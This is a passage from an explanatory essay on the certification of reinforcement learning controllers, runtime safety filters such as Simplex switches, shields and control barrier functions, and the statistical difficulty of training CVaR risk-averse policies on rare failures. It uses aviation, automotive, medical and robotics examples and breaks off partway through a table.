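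In *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024), the second issue of its concept paper, EASA was cautious even about the methods it covered. For supervised learning, it would initially accept only applications whose learned components contained no level A or B items, those whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. For unsupervised learning, it would accept only level D, partly because methods for bounding generalisation errors were less mature. The paper defines RL but leaves guidance on it to a later issue. It also covers only systems that assist people or work with them under their full oversight.

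Bounds on generalisation are especially hard to establish for RL because a policy's actions partly determine the situations it meets. A small error can carry an aircraft into conditions that were rare in training, where further errors are more likely. An image classifier doesn't influence which photograph it receives next, so a developer can test it on a separate sample from the same source.

In November 2025 EASA followed with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves RL to a future extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA plans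 a second proposal to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

EASA added RL to its guidance in June 2026 with Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. EASA (2026) announced that the proposal would also address symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise from a distance or not at all. Comments were due by 12 August. The proposal is guidance for discussion, so it doesn't yet give applicants a settled route to approval.

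An unsigned summary of its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), says that EASA treats the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. The developer shows that the system produced an output within conditions it can handle, instead of tracing the output to a rule. It also says that a system that demonstrably improves overall safety could have its required assurance reduced by one level, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A risk-averse policy might benefit from this, but its developer would have to demonstrate the improvement.

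Industry standards are also unfinished. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and the engineering association SAE are jointly writing ED-324 (ARP6983 at SAE), which concerns the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report, described in its title as a "gap analysis", is due on 30 June 2027. It is intended to identify what ED-324 lacks for RL, so a complete standard for RL will probably take longer.

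Applicants can still negotiate special conditions for individual projects, and military and experimental aircraft follow other procedures. Applicants can also add a safety filter, which lets a certifier examine the filter more closely and rely less on the policy behind it. But an airliner manufacturer that wanted to give an RL policy control over a critical function in December 2026 would have to work out much of the evidence case by case.

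### A safety argument designed for RL

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues at the University of York propose what such evidence might look like. They adapt AMLAS, an existing method for supervised learning, to reinforcement learning. Developers can use the adapted method, AMLAS-RL, to build a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim.

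It has six stages. The developer first defines the system, its surroundings and the safety requirements for the learned component. The second stage turns these into requirements that RL engineers can use. The third produces plans for training, internal testing and verification, rather than the datasets used in supervised learning, because RL generates its own data. The developer then trains the policy, checks it against the requirements and finally tests it as part of the complete system. After a failure at any stage, the developer may have to return to an earlier one.

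Imrie and colleagues illustrate the process with a simulated delivery vehicle. It must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its destination before its energy runs out. It must not spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, a limit based on a hazard analysis of damage to the goods. Its probability of hitting an obstacle must not exceed 0.1, because recovering a damaged vehicle puts workers at risk. By the arithmetic above, 29 independent missions without a collision would support the collision requirement with 95% confidence. A level A function in an airliner would need about 100 million times that number of failure-free hours.

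The requirements concern whole sequences of behaviour because there is seldom a correct action to check at each step. Two are probabilities, the third is a fixed limit, and none is a CVaR. Imrie and colleagues mention risk-sensitive objectives only as background, among several ways to make training safer. A developer could use a risk-sensitive objective in the fourth stage, but an independent team would write the verification plan, and the policy would have to pass the same checks as any other. Imrie and colleagues also advise developers to assume that they can learn little about a policy's overall behaviour from the reward, and a CVaR calculated from that reward would have the same limitation.

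AMLAS-RL is a research proposal with a simulated example, and its thresholds are far looser than those for aircraft. It does show that the structure of a safety argument can accommodate RL, but finding strong enough evidence for such an argument remains difficult.

### Cars and medical devices

Road vehicles have a comparable system of levels. ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic safety in cars, grades hazards from A to D, with D the most demanding, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. The standard covers malfunctions, but a learned policy can cause a crash while its hardware and software work as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise because a function isn't good enough for the situation, as when a policy misjudges an unusual junction.

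The law varies more than the engineering standards. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal rules, which include no test of how well software drives, and some states also require permits for driverless cars. The European Union requires approval before sale. Its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, so manufacturers combine driving records with simulation, track tests and a safety argument. None of these rules prescribes what a policy should maximise during training.

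Medical device regulators look at a product's effect on patients as well as its software. The international software standard IEC 62304 has three safety classes, and the strictest applies when a failure could contribute to death or serious injury. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration clears many moderate-risk devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and generally requires clinical evidence for the highest-risk class. Trials of automated insulin pumps usually report the time patients spend with dangerously low blood glucose as well as their average glucose. These trials provide evidence about bad outcomes, but they don't assess whether the pump was designed to avoid them.

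Clinical trials are also too small to rule out rare harms. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the 3/n rule to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Regulators therefore depend partly on reports of harm after a device goes on sale. They can do this because a rate of harm that would be intolerable for an airliner may be acceptable for a treatment with large benefits.

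### Is a risk-averse policy harder to certify?

The difficulties with tracing, coverage and generalisation apply to both risk-averse and risk-neutral policies. If the developer uses a risk measure only during training, the resulting network may have the same size and shape as a risk-neutral one. Nothing in the published aviation guidance would make the risk-averse network harder to approve.

A policy that applies a risk measure while it runs requires somewhat more evidence. The aircraft has to carry a network that estimates the distribution of returns, and the developer must show that errors in its estimates don't lead to dangerous actions. An adjustable risk setting, like the one on the ANYmal robot, adds to the work because the policy behaves differently at each setting. The developer could avoid most of that extra work by fixing the setting before certification.

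CVaR also fits the form of the requirements poorly. Aviation rules set a frequency limit for each severity of failure, while CVaR combines severity and frequency in one number. Suppose one system causes 1 unit of harm with probability 10⁻³ per hour, another causes 1,000 units with probability 10⁻⁶ per hour, and both are otherwise harmless. They have the same average harm. They also have the same average harm over the worst 5% of hours, 0.02 units, because CVaR in this example is simply the average divided by α. But if the smaller harm is a minor failure and the larger one a catastrophe, the first system is just within its limit and the second exceeds its limit a thousandfold. A constraint on the probability of each kind of failure would fit the rules better.

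The mismatch and the lack of direct credit give developers less reason to use CVaR. It makes training more complicated, and it would help with approval only if the resulting policy passed checks that an ordinary one would fail. That is plausible, but developers can pursue the same goal with heavier penalties or more varied training.

Legged robots are a better test of how much certification matters, because a manufacturer can generally sell one without a regulator reviewing how it was trained to walk. That freedom is a large part of why companies have used RL in these robots. If certification were what kept risk measures out of use, legged robots should have been the first to use them. Yet Schneider and colleagues reported that the walking controllers in service in 2023 didn't model risk explicitly. American rules also let Waymo choose its training objective, but its choice is unknown. Certification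 can explain much of why airliners don't use RL, but the designers of walking robots must have had other reasons for leaving risk measures out.

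## Why add a safety filter instead of a risk-averse objective?

Developers can also handle safety with a filter that replaces the policy's unsafe actions. They can then train the policy to maximize average return, which might explain why developers who deploy RL don't use risk measures.

Safety filters don't require a learned policy, and the unverified controller they override can be a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A filter called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare. Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance.

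### How a filter works

At each step, the unverified controller proposes an action. A monitor calculates whether the action would keep the system in a safe set. If so, the action passes through unchanged. Otherwise, a verified backup controller takes over, or the filter substitutes the closest safe action.

The safe set has to exclude states where an accident has become unavoidable, as well as accidents themselves. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it. A state is safe only if the backup could prevent an accident from there on.

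Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s. Its brakes can take off 5 m/s every second, and half a second passes before they bite. For speed v, delay τ and braking b, the car needs a gap of

vτ + v²/(2b) = 5 + 10 = 15 metres.

The backup must therefore start braking before the gap falls below 15 metres. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the car moves a metre between checks, so the filter has to brake at any gap under 16 metres. The formula also assumes that the car doesn't speed up during the delay. If the car is accelerating at 2 m/s² when the filter steps in, it needs about 17.4 metres to stop.

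On a wet road that allows only 2.5 m/s² of braking, the same car needs 5 + 20 = 25 metres. The table shows what happens when the filter's braking figure is right or wrong.

| Road | Filter's braking figure | Gap when braking begins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5 m/s² | 15 m | Stops at the obstacle |
| Wet | 5 m/s² | 15 m | Hits it at about 7 m/s |
| Wet | 2.5 m/s² | 25 m | Stops at the obstacle |
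| Dry | 2.5 m/s² | 25 m | Stops 10 m short |

If the braking figure, the delay and the measured distance are right, the car never hits the obstacle, whatever the policy proposes, even if the policy is untrained or badly flawed. In the second row, the code and the mathematics are correct, but one premise is false. A cautious designer could always assume a wet road, but the car would then lose ten metres of usable space on dry days. A sensor that measures grip would avoid this loss, but the guarantee would then depend on the sensor.

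A risk-averse policy might also learn to leave a generous gap. The size of that gap would depend on how often the training simulator included wet roads, how heavily the reward penalised crashes and which risk level the designer chose, so nobody could calculate it in advance from the vehicle's braking performance.

### Switches, shields and barrier functions

The braking filter is an example of the Simplex architecture, in which either the unverified controller or the backup has full control at any moment. Some versions return control to the unverified controller once the danger has passed. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, studied a version that never returns control, on a simulated six-rotor drone whose backup cuts the thrust and opens a parachute. They trained the switch itself with RL, using a large penalty for leaving the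 permitted airspace and a smaller one for opening the parachute. They restricted the switch to a linear function of quantities such as velocity, wind and the direction of the nearest boundary, because a deep network would have been too hard to verify. The learned switch consistently outperformed one designed by hand.

Before allowing an action, the monitor has to test whether the backup could still rescue the system afterwards. A popular rule instead simulates the unverified controller a short way ahead and switches to the backup only if the simulation ends in an accident. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows with counterexamples that this rule is unsafe. On the dry road, a monitor that looks one second ahead predicts no collision until the gap has shrunk to 10 metres, but the car needs 15.

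A shield enforces rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "never enter the crossing while a train is approaching". To build one, software marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state from which the environment could force the system into a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced shields for RL and found that shielded systems performed at least as well as unshielded ones in every test. The method needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and building the shield takes a lot of computation when there are many states.

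Control barrier functions suit continuous motion and usually intervene more gently. The designer chooses a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Deng, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *TRUST-UP*, who apply the method to drones, state the condition that every action u must satisfy. In its simplest form it is

dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where κ is a positive constant. The system may approach the edge, but only ever more slowly as h shrinks.

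For the car on a dry road, without the delay, h can be the distance left after full braking: h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the gap. If u is the car's acceleration, the condition becomes u ≤ b(κh/v − 1). With κ = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the car may not accelerate at a gap of 20 metres, must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder at 15 metres, and must brake at the full 5 m/s² at 10 metres. At each step the filter finds the permitted u that minimises (u − u_proposed)². This is a small quadratic programme, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. At a gap of 15 metres, the filter replaces a proposal to accelerate with braking at 2.5 m/s², but leaves a proposal to brake at 3 m/s² unchanged.

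### What an assessor gains

An assessor can verify the filter without examining the policy. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification doesn't become harder as the policy grows more complex, and that developers needn't repeat it when they change the policy. To check the braking filter, an assessor needs the formula, the code, and evidence about the brakes, the delay and the sensors, but not the policy's weights or training objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (Sherifi, 2024) suggests pairing a learned controller with backup procedures that engineers develop under the existing aviation standards. Waymo's partly AI-based check on planned paths has a similar structure.

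A theorem supports keeping average return as the objective. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect filter, which blocks every action that could take the system out of the largest possible safe set and allows all others. A policy behind this filter can do anything a safe policy could do and nothing else, so the policy with the highest average return behind the filter is also the best of all policies whose probability of failure is zero, as a hard constraint requires. Ordinary RL algorithms that converge without the filter still converge with it.

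Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless warn that even with a filter, engineers need some confidence in the controller behind it. Suppose a policy proposes a fatal action once every 1,000 hours and the filter misses one in a million of these actions. If the misses are independent of the circumstances, the accident rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure in a large aeroplane. If the policy proposed a fatal action every hour, the rate would rise to 10⁻⁶. It is also doubtful that the misses are independent, because heavy rain could both cause the policy to make errors and make the filter's braking figure wrong.

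### Safety and performance in experiments

Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and circle quickly inside a walled square in the other. Their better filter simulated each proposed action followed by the backup, and allowed the action only if the robot could still stop safely. With this filter, there were no violations during training in any of the five runs per task, and the final policies earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe, reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

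A filter can even improve performance by making bolder behaviour acceptable. *Learning When to Act* (2026) studies policies that also choose how long to wait before the next control update. Without a shield, these policies used 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per episode as with one. A reward designed to encourage stability could not replace the shield.

Crowds are much harder to navigate. In *DiffCVaR*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot crossing a 12-metre square among 20 moving obstacles that didn't make way for it. They tested each method in 500 trials.

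| Controller | Collisions | Time per successful trip |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR filter with no learned policy | 45.4% | 6.6 s |
| Learned policy alone | 41.8% | 6.2 s |
| The same policy with a CVaR filter added afterwards | 35.0% | 6.8 s |
| Policy trained through a filter that ignores uncertainty | 16.2% | 6.5 s |
| Policy trained through a CVaR filter | 2.6% | 6.9 s |

Adding a filter to a finished policy made successful trips about 10% slower, and the robot still collided on more than a third of its trips. Training the policy and filter together worked far better, though some of the improvement came from a network that interpreted the crowd better. With that network and no filter, the collision rate was 19.6%. The effect on trip time is also unclear, because a second comparison in the paper gives 14.4 seconds per successful trip for the best design, at the same collision rate.

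The 2.6% was measured in simulation and is not guaranteed. Wang and colleagues allowed a total risk of 0.5 in every tenth of a second, so the minimum probability of a safe seven-second trip that their formula guarantees is less than one in a million. The simulator also gave the filter the true distribution of the obstacles' movements, which a real robot would have to estimate.

### Where filters fail

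Collisions remained common in the crowd partly because the filter sometimes had no safe action to choose. The car has the same problem if a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. Full braking is the best response, but the car still reaches the pedestrian at about 5.5 m/s. In a quadratic programme, this means that no action satisfies all the constraints. Wang and colleagues kept their programme solvable by adding slack, which lets the filter break a constraint in return for a penalty, but the guarantee doesn't apply while the constraint is broken.

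Constraints can also conflict with each other. The drones in *TRUST-UP* have to keep a target within sensor range, stay clear of everything else and respect a thrust limit. Deng and colleagues relax the thrust limit during emergency manoeuvres to make a solution easier to find. They also assume known bounds on other objects' speed and acceleration, and up-to-date shared estimates of where everything is. Even in the simple car example, a sensor error can cause a crash. If the distance sensor reads two metres too long, the dry-road filter brakes late and the car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

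A filter's model may leave out important parts of the machine's dynamics. A quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, but many quadrotor filters only adjust the target position and leave the tilting to a separate controller. Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* that the vehicle's actual motion can then differ from the motion the filter specifies. Their filter models the full dynamics and adjusts the torques directly.

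Designers can allow for such errors with wider margins, but these limit what the system can do. Miller and colleagues show that even a correct switch can block a controller that would have behaved safely on its own. A policy that doesn't account for the filter may keep proposing the same unsafe action, and the system can switch rapidly between the policy and the filter.

A filter also needs a safe fallback, which some machines lack. A car can stop and a small drone can open a parachute, but a four-legged robot halfway up a step can't safely freeze. Such a robot's state has dozens of dimensions, and the exact method for calculating the largest safe set becomes impractical beyond about six, according to Oh and colleagues. Neural networks can approximate the set for larger systems, but an assessor must then examine another network. Filters are therefore a plausible reason why developers of driverless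 cars might not need a risk-averse objective, but a weaker explanation for why walking robots use risk-neutral controllers.

Finally, a filter does not prevent harms that its designers didn't specify. The braking filter would stop the car abruptly even with a lorry close behind, because its only constraint concerns what lies ahead. Deng and colleagues describe a drone that swerves around a pedestrian at the last second, meeting its collision limit but still frightening the pedestrian. They propose larger distances around people than around objects, but designers can add such a rule only after they have thought of the harm. The problem is worse for language model safeguards, since few of the possible harms can be written as limits on a physical state.

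### Does a cautious policy still help?

Designers can put a risk measure in the filter, the policy or both. *DiffCVaR* puts one only in the filter and trains its policy on an ordinary average reward. *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) also propose filters with adjustable risk aversion that rely on a known safe policy as a fallback. The 2023 paper mentions that too much caution can cause what control theorists call "neurotic breakdown", in which the criterion becomes so pessimistic that every course of action looks equally hopeless.

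The most direct test of a risk-averse policy behind a filter comes from finance. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) trained a policy with a CVaR objective to offset the risks of a portfolio of options, and passed its trades through a barrier-function filter that enforced trading limits. With a risk-neutral objective, the filter still enforced these limits, but losses in the worst cases were larger. The test used synthetic markets, and the paper does not report how much larger the losses were.

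A safety filter treats all behavior within its limits as equally safe. It doesn't distinguish a car that brakes violently ten times a day from one that never needs to, as long as both stay within the limits. If hard braking, wear and near misses reduce the reward, a risk-averse objective favors policies that make days with many of them less likely.

A risk-averse policy could also help when the filter's assumptions fail. Suppose it has learned to drive at 7 m/s where a risk-neutral policy drives at 10, and the filter brakes too late because it wrongly assumes the road is dry. Both cars hit an obstacle, but the slower one hits it at about 5 m/s instead of 7, with half the energy. This benefit depends on the policy having encountered slippery roads and crashes in training.

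That condition conflicts with training behind a filter. A perfect filter removes every crash from the training data, so the worst 5% of returns come only from slow or uncomfortable trips. Maximising CVaR then teaches the policy to avoid those trips, but gives it no more incentive than a risk-neutral objective would to stay away from the edge of the safe set. To teach the policy to be cautious about crashes, designers would need to train it partly without the filter or use a reward that falls whenever the filter intervenes.

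The second remedy doesn't require a risk measure such as CVaR. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) filtered a humanoid robot's actions during training and also rewarded it for safer ones. The trained policy avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world without the filter. Without it, an assessor would lose an independent check, but the robot had learned much of the safe behavior the filter enforced.

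## Can an agent learn the tail of its outcomes?

A safety filter removes crashes from a policy's training data. Even without a filter, crashes become rarer as the policy improves, so a risk-averse objective depends most on the events with the least data. This scarcity slows training, sometimes stops it, and makes the learned estimates least reliable in the tail. Many algorithms described as optimising CVaR also optimise something else instead.

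### Learning from one episode in twenty

A common way to train a policy for CVaR is a policy gradient. In its ordinary form, a program runs a batch of N episodes and adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make the actions in high-return episodes more likely. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the CVaR version. It finds the α-quantile q of the batch's returns and uses only the episodes at or below it:

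gradient ≈ (1/αN) Σ (Rᵢ − q) ∇ log P_θ(actions in episode i), summed over episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q.

Each factor Rᵢ − q is zero or negative, so the update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely. The other episodes contribute nothing, so at α = 0.05 the policy learns from only 50 of 1,000 episodes. In one of Greenberg and colleagues' tests, with α = 0.01 and a batch of 400 episodes, it learns from four.

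The estimates also become noisier as α shrinks. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that the relative variance of a CVaR constraint estimated from N episodes grows in proportion to 1/(αN). Reducing α from 0.05 to 0.0005 therefore takes 100 times as many episodes for the same relative precision.

A cleverer algorithm can't avoid the whole cost. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove a lower limit for iterated CVaR, which applies the measure afresh at each step. They assume a simulator that can start from any state, try any action and return a random next state. Suppose a problem has S states and A actions, and the designer wants a policy within ε of the best. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Apart from constants and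 logarithms, the numbers of samples needed are

risk-neutral: SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

iterated CVaR, at least: (1−γα)SA / ((1−γ)⁴αε²).

The second divided by the first is (1−γα)/((1−γ)α). This equals 1 in the risk-neutral case, α = 1. With γ = 0.99, it is about 1,900 at α = 0.05 and about 20,000 at α = 0.005. The limit applies to the hardest problems of a given size, so many practical ones will need less data. But the algorithm that Deng and colleagues analyse is guaranteed to succeed only with a number of samples that grows as 1/α². They also study an agent that optimises only for the worst possible path. It needs about SA/p_min samples, where p_min is the smallest probability of any transition that can happen. If that probability is one in a million, the agent needs roughly a million samples of every action in every state.

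The two-route robot faces the same problem when crashes are rare. At a crash probability of 10⁻⁶, it takes 100 million trips on average to produce 100 crashes, which is enough to estimate the crash rate to within about 10%. One robot making a trip every minute would need 190 years. A simulator running 10,000 trips a second would need less than three hours, but its estimate would apply to the real robot only if it included whatever causes the real crashes.

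At α = 0.05, those crashes would hardly affect the robot's choice, because the short route's CVaR is 9.998. The long route is better only when α is below 0.0000275. At that level, the tail of 1.8 million short trips contains 50 trips, and on average fewer than two of them are crashes. A risk-neutral robot sees just as few crashes, but they lower its mean return by only 0.00011, so it loses almost nothing by that measure if it misses them. As α gets smaller, the objective depends more on events the robot has never experienced.

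### Blindness to success

Discarding most of the batch can also prevent learning when failures are common. Suppose that the short route crashes on 40% of trips and that an untrained robot picks each route half the time. About 20% of all trips end in a crash, so in a batch of 400 the worst 5% are all crashes with a return of −100, and the quantile q is also −100. Every Rᵢ − q is zero, and so is the gradient. The robot takes the long route about 200 times in each batch, but the update uses none of those trips. A risk-neutral robot would use the whole batch, in which the short route averages −34 and the long route +6, and would soon learn to take the long route.

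The objective itself is flat here. CVaR stays at −100 until the robot takes the short route on fewer than one trip in eight, so a small improvement earns nothing. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". They define a tail barrier as a fraction β of returns tied at the lowest value, and prove that when β is larger than α,

P(escape within n updates) ≤ n exp(−2N(β − α)²).

For the robot, β = 0.2, α = 0.05 and N = 400, so the probability of escaping within 1,000 updates is below one in 60,000. Larger batches make escape less likely, because the robot escapes only if a batch happens to contain unusually few crashes. The theorem requires exact ties, so it would not apply if faster crashes did more damage, because the worst crashes would then still produce a gradient. The bound is also weak when β is only slightly larger than α.

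Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulated maze. The agent loses one point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching the goal. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes a random number of points, averaging 32. Over all trips on this path, the average loss to the guard is only 6.4 points, so the short path has the better mean return. In the worst 5% of those trips, the average loss to the guard is about 76 points, so the long path has the better CVaR at α = 0.05.

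The standard CVaR method never learned the long path. Early in training, up to 90% of episodes reached neither the guard nor the goal, and all of these scored −32. Even when the agent took the long path in up to half of its episodes, none of those episodes was among the worst 5%. Starting from a policy trained in the ordinary way didn't help, because that policy already preferred the short path.

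### Making bad luck more common

Greenberg and colleagues proposed two changes. The first is to start training at α = 1 and lower it gradually to the intended level over the first 80% of training, so that the optimiser uses successful episodes while the policy is still forming. The second is importance sampling, which makes dangerous conditions more frequent in training and weights each episode to correct for this. The program learns which conditions are dangerous from the worst episodes.

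In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when training combined both changes. With the gradual schedule alone, it learned the short path, because it was only mildly risk-averse for most of its training. With importance sampling alone, it still didn't learn from its successful episodes.

In a second test, a simulated car followed an erratic driver for 30 seconds. The driver ahead chose a new manoeuvre 20 times per episode and braked hard with probability 0.002 each time, so about 4% of episodes included an emergency stop. At α = 0.01, the combined method reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% and avoided the rare accidents that occurred under the risk-neutral policy. The standard CVaR method did worse than the risk-neutral policy even on CVaR. In a third test, the methods managed computer servers that faced occasional surges in demand. The standard method kept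 eight servers running at all times, while the combined method kept five and added more when a surge came.

Importance sampling could in principle solve the two-route robot's problem too. Suppose its one-in-a-million crashes happen whenever there is ice on the short route, and only then. A simulator could put ice on a tenth of the trips and give each icy trip a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. A thousand trips would then contain about 100 crashes instead of almost certainly none. But the designer has to know that ice might matter and be able to control it in the simulator. Extreme weights also make training unstable, so Greenberg and colleagues kept theirs between 1/5 and 5. Raising an icy trip's weight from 10⁻⁵ to 1/5 would make training treat ice as 20,000 times as common as it is.

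### Using the whole batch

Other researchers have looked for ways to learn from every episode without controlling the conditions. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) compares several of them. One, return capping, lowers any return above a cap to that cap and then maximises the mean. The right cap is the α-quantile of returns under the best CVaR policy, so the designer usually doesn't know the cap before finding that policy. For the two-route robot at p = 0.02 and α = 0.05, the correct cap is 6, which makes the robot choose the long route, whereas a cap of 10 would make it choose the short one.

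Predictive CVaR weights each reward by a learned estimate of the probability that the episode will end in the tail. Policy mixing combines a risk-averse policy with a risk-neutral one and works best when the two would choose the same action in most situations.

Luo and Delage's own method uses the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles at levels below α. Unlike CVaR, a quantile of the total return satisfies an equation similar to Bellman's, so every step of every episode can improve the quantile estimate. The method adds a quantile term to the CVaR gradient, which designers can gradually remove during training.

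The experiments used a maze, a lunar-landing game and a pendulum-balancing task. With batches of 20 episodes, a plain CVaR gradient at α = 0.1 learns from only two episodes per batch, and it failed to learn anything useful in the maze. Return capping often found good routes there, but not always the cautious one. The quantile method learned the cautious route quickly. In the landing game, one side of the landing area gave a random bonus averaging zero, and only the quantile method almost always landed on the other side.

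These results are encouraging, but the trade-offs were easy. In the landing and pendulum tasks, the random rewards were common, and avoiding them didn't lower the average return. Luo and Delage left out several standard walking and running tasks because an agent could score well by wandering near where it started, which made caution hard to recognise. They also haven't proved that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point.

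### Errors in the learned distribution

Many algorithms use a critic, a network that estimates future returns, to guide the policy. Errors in a distributional critic's quantiles carry over into its estimate of CVaR. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove a bound on the resulting error. If δ is the root-mean-square error over all the quantiles, then the error in CVaR is at most

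δ/√α.

The bound comes from averaging the quantile errors over the worst fraction α in the case where all of the error falls there. With δ = 1, the CVaR error could be as large as 4.5 at α = 0.05 and 1,000 at α = 10⁻⁶. If the errors were the same size at every quantile, the CVaR error could be no larger than δ.

When failures are rare, a critic's error tends to be in the tail. Suppose a critic has never seen the two-route robot crash and predicts +10 for every quantile of the short route. At p = 0.02, it is wrong by 110 on 2% of the quantiles, so δ = 110 × √0.02, or about 15.6. The CVaR error at α = 0.02 is 110, the largest the bound allows. At p = 10⁻⁶, δ falls to 0.11, which looks like an excellent fit, but the CVaR error at α = 10⁻⁶ is still 110. A network with 100 evenly spaced quantiles couldn't represent a crash this rare even with unlimited data, because its lowest quantile is at 0.5%.

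A CVaR constraint can still be better than a constraint on the average cost. Keswani and colleagues compare the two for costs that are never negative. With a limit of 25, δ = 1 and α = 0.05, the true average cost of the worst 5% of episodes is at most about 29.5 if the critic's CVaR estimate meets the limit. It could be as high as 520 if only the critic's estimate of the mean does.

Their algorithm had the lowest cost on seven of ten simulated robot tasks. Although it uses a critic, it sets the penalty for danger by calculating CVaR from the actual costs of recent episodes, so an error in the critic can't by itself relax the penalty.

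Tangri and Calliess found that CVaR methods often miss their safety target. They required each algorithm to keep the probability of exceeding a cost limit at or below 2% in three simulated tasks, and trained it 30 times on each. One CVaR method, which used a distributional critic, met the target in 0% of runs with a four-legged "ant", 87% with a robot avoiding hazards, and 53% on a small frozen lake. A second CVaR method met it in 3%, 47% and 0% of runs, respectively. In theory, a CVaR constraint is stricter than a 2% limit on the probability, so these failures came from estimation and training rather than the choice of measure.

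### Inferring the tail from other data

A designer can estimate how often rare outcomes occur from the common ones, instead of waiting for the rare ones to happen. The simplest way is to assume that costs follow a normal distribution. In Tangri and Calliess's ant task, a violation would occur about once in a billion episodes under that assumption, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

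Their alternative, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean μ and variance σ². For a cost C and a limit ℓ above the mean,

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

Canary learns the mean and variance of the cost from the whole batch. It met the 2% target in 100%, 87% and 87% of runs on the three tasks, but earned less reward than the critic-based CVaR method on all of them. To guarantee at most a 2% chance of exceeding the limit, the inequality requires the limit to be seven standard deviations above the mean, whereas about two would be enough if costs were normally distributed. A one-in-a-million guarantee requires 1,000 standard deviations. Canary's estimates also stay stable only if many episodes incur some cost. A robot whose only cost is a rare crash would have to experience crashes to estimate the variance, just as it would to estimate CVaR.

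Extreme value theory, which statisticians use for floods and insurance losses, makes a less cautious inference. It says that for many distributions, losses beyond a high threshold u approximately follow

P(loss > u + y) = ζ(1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ),

where ζ is the probability of exceeding the threshold, s sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. As ξ approaches zero, the curve becomes exponential.

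The tolls in Greenberg and colleagues' maze are a favourable case for this method. They exceed 44 points on 5% of short-path trips, and the excess is exactly exponential with an average of 32. A statistician could calculate from the larger tolls alone that one trip in 10,000 has a toll above 243, without having seen such a trip. But if the fitted ξ were 0.2 instead of zero, with the same scale, that estimate would be about 440. The method also assumes that the extreme losses are larger versions of the ordinary ones. The two-route robot's successful trips all return +10, so no curve fitted to them would predict a return of −100.

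### The worst days or the worst steps

An algorithm with perfect estimates may still maximise the wrong quantity. Whole-episode CVaR, also called static CVaR, applies the risk measure once to the total return, while iterated CVaR applies it at every step to the value of what comes next.

Suppose an agent works one day at a time, with α = 0.1. It starts nine days in ten with +20 and the rest with 0. It can then accept a gamble that adds 2 with probability 90% and subtracts 10 with probability 10%, for an average gain of 0.8.

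| When the agent gambles | Mean for the day | Whole-day CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.00 | 0 |
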